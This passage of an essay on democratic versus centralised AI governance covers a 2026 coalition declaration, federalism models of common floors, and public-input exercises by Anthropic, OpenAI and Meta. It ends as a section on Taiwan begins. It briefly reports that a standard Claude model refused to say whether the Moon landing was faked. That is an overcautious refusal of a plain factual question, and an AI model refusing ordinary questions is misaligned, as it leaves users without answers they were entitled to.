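# Whether AI can be governed democratically without centralising control

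## The argument for shared rules and local freedom

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company policies and institutions through which people decide how to build and use artificial intelligence. Few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, while almost a billion people use such systems in their daily lives.

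Control of AI is democratic when the people affected by AI can set or change binding decisions about it, directly or through bodies answerable to them. It is centralised when decisions, or the capacity to build AI, are concentrated in one body such as a company, a state or a world authority. A single world regulator with an elected board would be democratic and very centralised, while fifty private laboratories that answered to nobody would be neither.

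Some people hold that the world can have democratic control of AI without centralising it. Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. AI affects everyone, including people who never chose to use it.
2. People whom a decision affects should share control over it.
3. Concentrated control over AI is dangerous in itself, whoever holds it.
4. So a broad coalition of humanity should set common rules on development, safety and privacy.
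5. Within those rules, states and individuals should be free to configure and modify the tools they use.

The argument depends on step 2 more than it appears to. Many decisions, such as how to design a car engine, affect people who have no direct say in them, and societies mostly handle this through regulators and courts. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to "democratizing AI" along these lines. According to the Odyssean Institute, which itself favours citizen deliberation, he argues that extra participation is resource intensive and morally myopic, and that it would be better to improve the democratic quality of existing administrative and executive processes. An agency answerable to an elected legislature is still a form of democratic control, so his objection applies more to the method than to the aim.

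The steps are also in tension with one another. A coalition strong enough to bind every developer would hold the kind of concentrated power that is dangerous according to step 3. A user who is free to modify a model may be able to remove whatever the common rules required its developer to include.

AI companies have endorsed versions of the argument. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) proposed that each user should be able to customise ChatGPT "up to limits defined by society", with public input on those limits. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on "extremely wide bounds". In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, again called for democratic processes to settle key decisions, but he added that OpenAI might at times have to trade some user empowerment for resilience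 and did not say who would make that trade.

### A coalition that wants limits and liberty

The closest thing to a coalition behind the argument met in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited about 90 political, community and religious figures. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The organisers deliberately excluded industry representatives, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which cites The Verge.

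In March the Future of Life Institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. According to Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Much of the text concerns common limits. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. They also want off-switches on powerful systems, independent review of highly autonomous ones before development, and safety tests for chatbots before release. Other principles protect individuals by barring AI from curtailing free speech, religious practice or association, and by letting people access, correct and delete their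 personal data, even from training sets.

This liberty is mostly protection from AI. None of the 33 principles gives users the right to modify a model, or states the right to set their own rules above a minimum, so the Declaration supports the first four steps of the argument far better than the fifth. Its support for step 4 is also incomplete, because it says major changes to work and civic life would need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" but names no body to establish whether that support exists.

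Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 80% of 1,004 likely US voters favoured the pro-human vision and 10% favoured fast, lightly regulated development, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The options were unbalanced because one combined human control with child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, so anyone who cared strongly about a single item had a reason to pick it. The published results include no question about whether Congress, a world body or an assembly of citizens should write the rules. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that opponents in Silicon Valley and the White House regard the institute's work as doomerism that would slow innovation and cede ground to China.

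### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies and campaigners often use the same word for different aims. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four of them.

Democratising *use* means making AI tools cheap and easy for many people to operate. Democratising *development* means letting more people help build and adapt them. In the BigScience project, for example, more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means sharing the money made from AI more widely. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind signatory firms to donate a meaningful share of their profits once those profits passed a threshold such as 1% of world economic output. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about use, development and profits.

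Wider access to AI and democratic governance of it can conflict. A tool for discovering drugs would directly help a fairly small circle of researchers, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. A public that governed such a tool might well vote to let only a few licensed laboratories use it and to distribute the medicines to everyone. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, since wider access is only as desirable as the people affected judge it to be.

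That ranking matters for step 5 because, if governance comes first, the public grants the freedom to configure and modify and can narrow it. Wide access also does not disperse power by itself, since OpenAI could serve the whole world and remain at the centre of it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasts control by a few companies with access for everybody, and leaves out the possibility of many competing providers.

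### Where someone can decide

How far common rules and local freedom can coexist depends on how developers make and distribute models. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer trains the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts, some reasoning ability and many of the text's biases. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the existing model behaves. For ChatGPT, OpenAI gave human reviewers guidelines for rating possible answers, and the model generalised from those ratings to requests that nobody had anticipated. Because developers do not program each behaviour directly, they train the model to follow rules about what it may do, and this training can fail.

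The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. It can keep the model in-house, host it on its own servers and let people send requests, give selected researchers a copy, or publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

| Stage | What is open to decision | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Whether to train, on what data, at what scale | The developer, or a government with power over chips, data or licences |
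| Fine-tuning | Default behaviour and refusals | The developer, and the public if law or the company gives it a say |
| Release | In-house, hosted, restricted or open weights | The developer, or a regulator able to block release |
| Use of a hosted model | Settings, instructions, permitted customisation | The user, within limits that the provider can change |
| Use of an open-weight model | Further fine-tuning, removal of safeguards | Anyone with the hardware and skill |

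Common rules are most effective in the first three stages, where there are few actors to watch, and local freedom belongs mainly in the last two. Release links the two groups, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a hosted system.

### Who speaks for the public, and at what level

Seger and colleagues weigh several ways to involve the public. Legislatures and standards bodies already exist, but their reach is limited to democratic societies. Open consultations can gather many views, but participants select themselves, so there is little basis for treating the results as representative of anyone else.

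A citizens' assembly avoids that problem through sortition, in which organisers choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group mirrors a population. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In principle, organisers could draw them from the whole world. Seger and colleagues look to democratic processes for legitimacy, meaning that people accept a decision as fair and well considered even when they dislike it. However, an assembly's recommendations bind no one unless a body with power has agreed to act on them.

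Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the most local level that can handle it effectively. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the account of the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal, who distinguishes two dimensions of the principle, effectiveness and self-determination. Effectiveness can favour a higher level or a more local one, since some problems exceed what local institutions can manage. Self-determination always favours the more local level, because governing oneself is valuable even where a higher body would do the job more efficiently. A country that wants its own rules for AI in schools can appeal to both considerations, but if it wants its own rules for models capable of helping to design a pathogen, it can appeal only to self-determination.

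Polycentric governance divides authority among several overlapping centres, none of which commands all the others. Its best-known theorist is Elinor Ostrom, who also drew up design principles for communities that manage a shared resource. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) expects overlapping jurisdictions to find out sooner what works locally, because they can try different rules, and expects scattered veto points to make the system harder to capture. Both are still predictions, as the paper leaves measurement to future work. Scattered vetoes can also block a rule that nearly everyone wants.

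*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that societies coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and interoperability while remaining free to experiment elsewhere. This amounts to a common floor, a minimum rule that binds everyone but leaves each state or user free to decide what to do beyond it.

### When local choice wins

The question of how high the floor should be is close to one economists have long asked about taxes and public services. Wallace Oates gave the classic answer in 1972. Local choice does at least as well as any uniform level of a service, and better where preferences differ, provided that a central government can offer only one uniform level, costs are the same whoever provides the service, and no effects cross borders. Wallis and Oates explain in *Decentralization in the Public Sector* that the gain comes from tailoring provision to smaller and more homogeneous groups.

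The result weakens when one place's choices cause harms or benefits in another, because local governments tend to ignore these spillovers. *Optimal fiscal federalism* then describes a choice between two kinds of waste, too much uniformity under central provision or neglected spillovers under local provision.

A small example shows the trade-off. Two regions regulate AI on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. Region A prefers 2 and region B prefers 8. Each loses the squared distance between its own rule and its preference, plus *k* times the amount by which the other region's rule falls short of 10:

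Loss to A = (A's rule − 2)² + *k* × (10 − B's rule)

Loss to B = (B's rule − 8)² + *k* × (10 − A's rule)

The larger *k* is, the more a lax neighbour hurts. Under free local choice, each region picks its favourite rule because its own rule does not affect the harm it receives, and the total loss is 10*k*. The best uniform rule is 5 + *k*/2, up to the maximum of 10. The best floor that still leaves B free is 2 + *k*/2, as long as that stays below 8.

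| Arrangement | Total loss at *k* = 4 | Total loss at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Free local choice (A at 2, B at 8) | 40 | 100 |
| Best uniform rule | 50 (both at 7) | 68 (both at 10) |
| Best floor that leaves B free | 36 (A at 4, B at 8) | 75 (A at 7, B at 8) |

With moderate spillovers, the floor does best, and a uniform rule does worse than no common rule because it forces A far above its preference and B below its own. The uniform rule suits large spillovers better, overtaking free choice at *k* = 6 and the floor at about *k* = 8.5. At *k* = 10, a floor of 10 would match the uniform rule's 68, but only by leaving nobody room to go higher.

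The totals do not show how the losses are divided between A and B. At *k* = 4 the floor cuts B's loss from 32 to 24 but raises A's from 8 to 12. A has no reason to join voluntarily unless B offers something worth more than 4 in return, and B can offer up to 8 without ending up worse off. At *k* = 10 the uniform rule raises A's loss from 20 to 64, so A would need more than 44 in return. A coalition that cannot compel its members needs a way to compensate those who lose, whether with money, access to technology or help with enforcement.

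The model leaves out a lot. Real rules differ in kind as well as strictness, people within each region disagree, and governments misreport what they want. The model also omits the value of self-government and what regions learn by watching each other's experiments. Its assumption that a central authority would impose the same rule on both regions is questionable too. At *k* = 4, an authority that knew both regions' preferences could set A's rule at 4 and B's at 10, bringing the total down to 32. Larger spillovers also don't always favour central control. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) identifies an exception where local governments would spend more on a public good than a central one. Larger spillovers then let residents elsewhere benefit more from that extra spending, which strengthens the case for local control.

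### When the least careful actor sets the level

In the example, an extra point of strictness in one region always helps the other by the same amount, but some dangers work differently. Economists call safety a weakest-link public good when the least careful contributor sets the level for everyone. On a low island where each household maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however much the neighbours have spent on theirs. If the two regions faced such a danger, their shared protection would be the lower of the two rules, which is 2, and B's extra six points would add no protection.

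Open weights can create this situation, because a file that one developer publishes will run in any country. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later someone leaked them on a public file-sharing network. If a model could help someone make a weapon, even the strictest country would be exposed to the decisions of the least careful developer able to build such a model. That country could still strengthen its own defences, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends because other safeguards will sometimes fail. Many other harms are more local. A biased hiring tool, for example, mainly hurts applicants where employers use it.

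When protection against a danger is only as strong as its weakest link, it matters more that every capable actor meets a minimum standard than that all follow identical rules. Rules stricter than the minimum add nothing to the shared protection, so states can differ in how far they exceed it without harming one another, but a single capable actor that doesn't meet the minimum can undo that protection. Each party may also hold back until it trusts the rest to join, a problem game theorists call the stag hunt.

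### The historical record on centralising

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to ask whether a single global institution should govern AI. One obstacle they found is that the more states an agreement includes, the weaker its obligations tend to be. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and it later withdrew anyway. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, because the leading AI powers are the states most likely to resist strict global rules.

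Large institutions are also slow to build. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947. The 125 parties to the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. Once established, a central body offers lobbyists a single target and may fail to adapt when the problem changes. A network of smaller institutions is harder to break all at once, although poorer actors, unlike powerful ones, cannot afford to send representatives to every forum.

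Part of the case for centralising is that fragmented regimes multiply meetings, reports and travel, which shuts out small states and civil society groups. They also produce contradictions. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments spent decades encouraging hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has concentrated authority, and its rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of a clash.

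Cihon and colleagues found mixed historical evidence on two matters. Where several forums exist, states can shift an issue to one with little power, but campaigners can also leave a deadlocked forum, as they did to secure the treaty banning landmines. Separate institutions sometimes come together without a central plan, as trade agreements eventually did in the World Trade Organization, though that took decades.

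These cases come from only a handful of regimes, so they show that each outcome can happen but give little idea of how often. Cihon and colleagues put more weight on how an institution is designed than on whether it is centralised, and warned that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They suggested that a central body could take on a limited set of linked issues, such as military and other high-risk uses of AI, or govern the computing hardware that AI runs on.

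## Public input into the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

A few companies control fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer decides what a model does by default and what it refuses to do. These companies can ask the public what it wants without waiting for a treaty or a new institution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all done so since 2022, usually with about 900 to 6,500 participants.

Whether people gain any control through public input depends largely on who chose the question and whether the company accepted a mandate, a prior commitment on what a public process may decide and what the organiser must do with the result. A company that chooses the question can keep its most important decisions out of the discussion, and one without a mandate can ignore any answer it dislikes.

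### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. Researchers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. During fine-tuning, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and further training makes such answers more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this method as easier for the public to understand and debate than the older one, in which crowdworkers choose between answers without stating the values behind their choices.

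In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to bring public input into AI development, tried letting members of the public write the constitution. Anthropic's short summary of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, explained that a few developers were setting the values of AI models and that the public had little say. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called public input crucial if AI was going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. The organisation chose Anthropic's method because written principles steer a model directly.

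For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them on race, which its tools did not track. The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out the people least familiar with AI, who may still be affected by it.

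The invitation to participants read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how the chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

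Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Some removals took judgement. For example, the researchers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but many AI agents can now send emails, so the proposal would be a serious one today.

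### How Polis scores agreement

Participants voted on a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions. Polis first identifies which participants tend to vote alike, because ranking statements by total votes would let a large bloc outvote a small one every time.

It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, one for each statement. A statistical technique called principal components analysis compresses each row into two coordinates, which places people with similar votes near one another on a map. A second technique, k-means clustering, divides the map into groups. Polis does this from the votes alone, without asking about party, age or income. In Anthropic's experiment it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. (The published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants.)

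For each statement, Polis then estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree with it:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If one person has voted on a statement and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. Polis multiplies all the groups' estimates together to get the statement's score, which Huang and colleagues call its group-aware consensus.

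Suppose there are two groups of 98 people and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 97 | 31 | 128 | 0.98 × 0.32 = 0.31 |
| Statement 2 | 61 | 61 | 122 | 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38 |

Statement 1 has six more supporters, but statement 2 ranks higher because most people in both groups agree with it.

Neither would have got into the public constitution. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Since no estimate can be higher than 1, a statement needed estimated support of at least 72.3% in each group to reach that score, or about 85% in each if support was equal.

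*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The cut-off was much stricter than a simple majority, but the objection holds for minorities too small or too scattered to form their own group. A statement opposed by 5% of each group and supported by everyone else would score about 0.9 and pass easily, even if those 5% were the people it affected most.

Selecting for agreement has another drawback. Half of the 275 statements scored 0.70 or more, so these Americans mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave, at least in general terms. It is harder to agree on what a model should do when two popular principles conflict, for instance when an honest answer would be unkind. The participants did not vote on such trade-offs, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve them.

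### What the public constitution changed

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and the other with Anthropic's standard ones.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused on bad behaviour to avoid.

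| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two human ratings are Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on both. This slightly overstates their similarity on harmlessness, where the standard model's lead was just large enough to be statistically significant. The lead was a small one of 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

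The bias test checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Disability was one of the categories in which the public model improved most, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have criticised such tests for missing the harms they are meant to capture.

Although a representative sample of Americans had shaped the public model, its answers to opinion-survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model's. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific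 consensus, while the standard model refused to answer.

None of these tests measured how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated this for any model trained on a constitution. So even if the principle that participants supported won the vote, nobody could tell them how closely the model followed it.

Anthropic and its partner chose the topic, the opening statements and the cut-off, but participants helped set the agenda because they could put their own proposals to a vote. They had no power over how Anthropic used the result. Anthropic ran the process as an experiment and had not promised to use the result in a product. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution.

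### Claude's constitution since the experiment

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who helps design citizens' assemblies, criticises the process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She says a few employees wrote the constitution after consulting Claude and some external specialists, without asking the model's tens of millions of users. She argues that the 2023 experiment showed public input to be workable, and that Anthropic lacks only the will to use it. She wants the company to open the next revision to the public and help bring about a global consultation on AI.

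Anthropic has consulted people on a much larger scale since 2023, but on a different subject. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. The topics included how people use AI and what they hope to use it for. A company can learn from such interviews what its customers want from the product, but they don't give anyone a vote on its rules.

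The 2023 method may also be a poor fit for the newer document. In the blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi describes Claude's constitution as a text about character and virtue, and OpenAI's equivalent as principles and rules of action. People can vote on rules one at a time, but it is hard to assemble a coherent character from 95 separate votes. An assembly that read and amended a complete draft would avoid this problem, though it would take far more of its members' time than casting a few dozen votes.

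### OpenAI's grants and its survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that funded ten outside teams to build prototypes for gathering public views about the use of AI. The teams were chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. At the launch, OpenAI said the experiments were not intended to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

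OpenAI later ran its own survey about the Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but that defaults are powerful and the company wanted the public's help in shaping them.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their comments in their own language. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, on subjects where reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking, but they did not review the Model Spec itself.

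To check whether these preferences matched the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and a different selection could have produced a different number. The AI model that applied the Model Spec had also been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its judgments may have matched people's partly because of that training.

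OpenAI then looked for changes that would close the gaps. In one approach, an AI model proposed amendments and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments by hand. The researcher could notice subtler wishes, such as wanting a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach will not work well with many more participants. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. OpenAI did not show participants the final versions to check that it had understood their views.

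OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political content for a general audience. The new wording clarified that this applied to any topic, party or politician, as long as the content did not manipulate particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics.

OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that had considerable support. Many participants favoured letting models tailor political content to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also wanted to let models write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions, but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports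 the same decisions and notes that final authority remained with OpenAI.

OpenAI made the decision on political targeting itself. Its argument was reasonable, and the decision might have been right. Participants judged one response at a time, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of several million voters. They could have considered that problem if they had been given evidence and a chance to discuss it.

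According to the study, OpenAI is also less likely to adopt a public proposal when the relevant rule ranks higher in the Model Spec. The public therefore has the least influence over the highest rules. These are the ones that users cannot change, so they come closest to a common minimum standard.

In January 2026, OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the responses into about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. The criteria were tested on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, some of them from the original study. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, on about three-quarters of pairs.

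Many of the criteria conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the model to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to include relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also made a condensed version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, but they warn that it often reflects the biases of the group's dominant views. OpenAI has suggested that it could eventually offer several sets of defaults based on different values, which would suit conflicts like this better than one compromise for everyone.

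### What users can change and what stays fixed

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users guide the model within the limits set by both.

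The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already distinguished root-level rules from defaults that users or developers could override. In the comparison, thezvi found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Model Spec itself still the only source of root-level instructions, which include limits on exposing private personal information and breaking the law. A user-level principle applies until the user explicitly overrides it. Guidelines are weaker, and the model can depart from them when the context implies that the user would want something else.

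A user can ask a model for an account of a court ruling from a particular political perspective, and the model may provide one. If the user has only mentioned being a committed Democrat in an earlier conversation, the model should still give a balanced account, because it should not assume the user wants slanted news based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

OpenAI's 2026 revision gave users some more control over how its models behave. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because preferences vary by language, culture and individual. It also moved the principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level, although thezvi reports that this may make no practical difference. The absolute prohibitions stayed the same.

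This arrangement resembles the last two steps of the argument for shared rules and local freedom, in which everyone has the same fixed limits and can configure models freely within them. But OpenAI proposed in 2023 that society should define the limits, whereas in the Model Spec the company defines them and can narrow the room for customisation whenever it revises the document. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used and how companies shape its behaviour. But collective alignment surveyed 1,000 people and the company could refuse their recommendations, so it may do little towards that goal.

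OpenAI has invited the public to comment on the new values in its Model Spec and the trade-offs between them, and says the comments will help improve the document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI also accepts that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Public comments can therefore affect users only to the extent that training makes the models follow it.

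### Meta's Community Forums

Meta gave its participants more time to think. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who met online in small groups to discuss bullying and harassment on its virtual reality platform. Meta organised the discussions with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy.

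The company then turned to generative AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed which principles should guide how chatbots deal with users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). At the next forum, in October 2024, the organisers asked how AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. A copy of Meta's *Community Forums* page lists a sample of 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, though Landemore puts attendance at each AI forum above 1,000.

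The forums used deliberative polling. Organisers recruit a representative sample of the population and survey its members before any discussion. Participants then receive balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts. At the end they answer the same survey again, and the difference in their answers measures how far their opinions changed.

Surveying the same people before and after a discussion shows changes of opinion that polls of two different groups would miss. If support for a proposal rises from 50 to 54 people out of 100, four people may have changed their minds, or 20 may have moved towards the proposal and 16 away from it. In the second case, the discussion affected many more people than the net change of four. Researchers can also survey a control group that does not take part, which helps them separate the effect of the discussion from that of news events.

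Before Meta's 2023 discussions, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and afterwards more than half did, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report. This increase invites suspicion because an AI company sponsored the event, and briefing material can influence opinion through what it leaves out. Stanford's role offers some protection, since its lab publishes the final report whether or not the results suit Meta.

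*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) gives Meta's reasons for holding the forums. Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company, argues that openness leads to more innovation and better, safer products, and that other companies, researchers and governments can learn from the published results.

Meta has committed to little more than listening to the public. It says on its transparency site that it shares the findings with teams across the company to "inform product and policy decisions", but a company can do that and still decide against public opinion. A representative told Democracy Technologies, a news site, that the commitment was "very real" but that Meta was still working out how best to build this kind of input into its systems. Landemore wants Meta to replace its occasional pilots with a permanent global institution.

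*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which houses the lab, holds that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and to understand the reasons for adopting it. A well-run forum can meet that standard even if the company rejects every recommendation. Under the argument for shared rules, the people affected should also share control over the decision.

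The more recent paper *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces a dataset, available from Meta's account on Hugging Face, in which people from five countries made 233,319 comparisons between AI responses. It mainly recommends deliberately generating responses that differ, because developers then learn much more about how people's preferences vary. If all the options are alike, people with very different values may choose the same one. OpenAI took a similar precaution in its survey by having a model write responses from several points of view. In both cases, though, participants could choose only between responses the researchers gave them.

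### The decisions that companies kept for themselves

All these exercises were about how products should treat their users. None covered whether the company should train a more capable model, how quickly it should release one, or what evidence of safety it should require first. Those decisions affect people who never use a chatbot, and these decisions are where common rules matter most when one developer's choice can endanger everyone.

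Companies have a fair reason not to promise to follow the results of processes like these. It would be reckless to let 1,000 people overturn a safety rule after ranking a few sets of responses, especially if they had heard no evidence about the risks. A company could still make a narrower commitment, such as adopting any recommendation that had broad support after deliberation unless the company published a specific safety objection. It could also let an independent body choose the question put to participants. Either step would make an unwelcome answer harder to ignore without handing over control of the company.

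A law could impose an obligation that companies have little reason to accept voluntarily. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would receive three months of training on AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse the drafts and test models trained on them, but would not choose between them. To win federal contracts, a company would have to train its model on one of the three chosen constitutions.

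This would give the council's choice real force without imposing a single constitution on everybody. Developers could still offer other customers models trained to different standards, and a company willing to give up government work could ignore the council. Frazier expects few to do so, because the contracts are lucrative and large private customers would probably come to prefer the same standard. The experts from government and industry who compiled the council's training material would have considerable influence, since they would decide what its members learned about AI before voting. The council would represent only Americans, although the companies it influenced serve users all over the world.

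## Taiwan's citizen deliberation on AI and online fraud

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, a government that consults the public can turn the answer into law and make companies obey it. In March 2024 Taiwan's government asked about 450 citizens how large online platforms should deal with AI-generated deception. Four months later the legislature passed a strict law on fraudulent advertising. The consultation's influence on the law is less clear than the timing suggests.

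### vTaiwan and the Uber dispute

In 2014 students and other citizens occupied Taiwan's legislature for three weeks because the ruling party was pushing through a trade agreement with China without review. Afterward, the government began working with g0v, a community of programmers and activists that had supported the occupation. Members of g0v built vTaiwan, an online process for discussing new rules. Audrey Tang, one of those activists, joined the cabinet in 2016 and became Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs in 2022.

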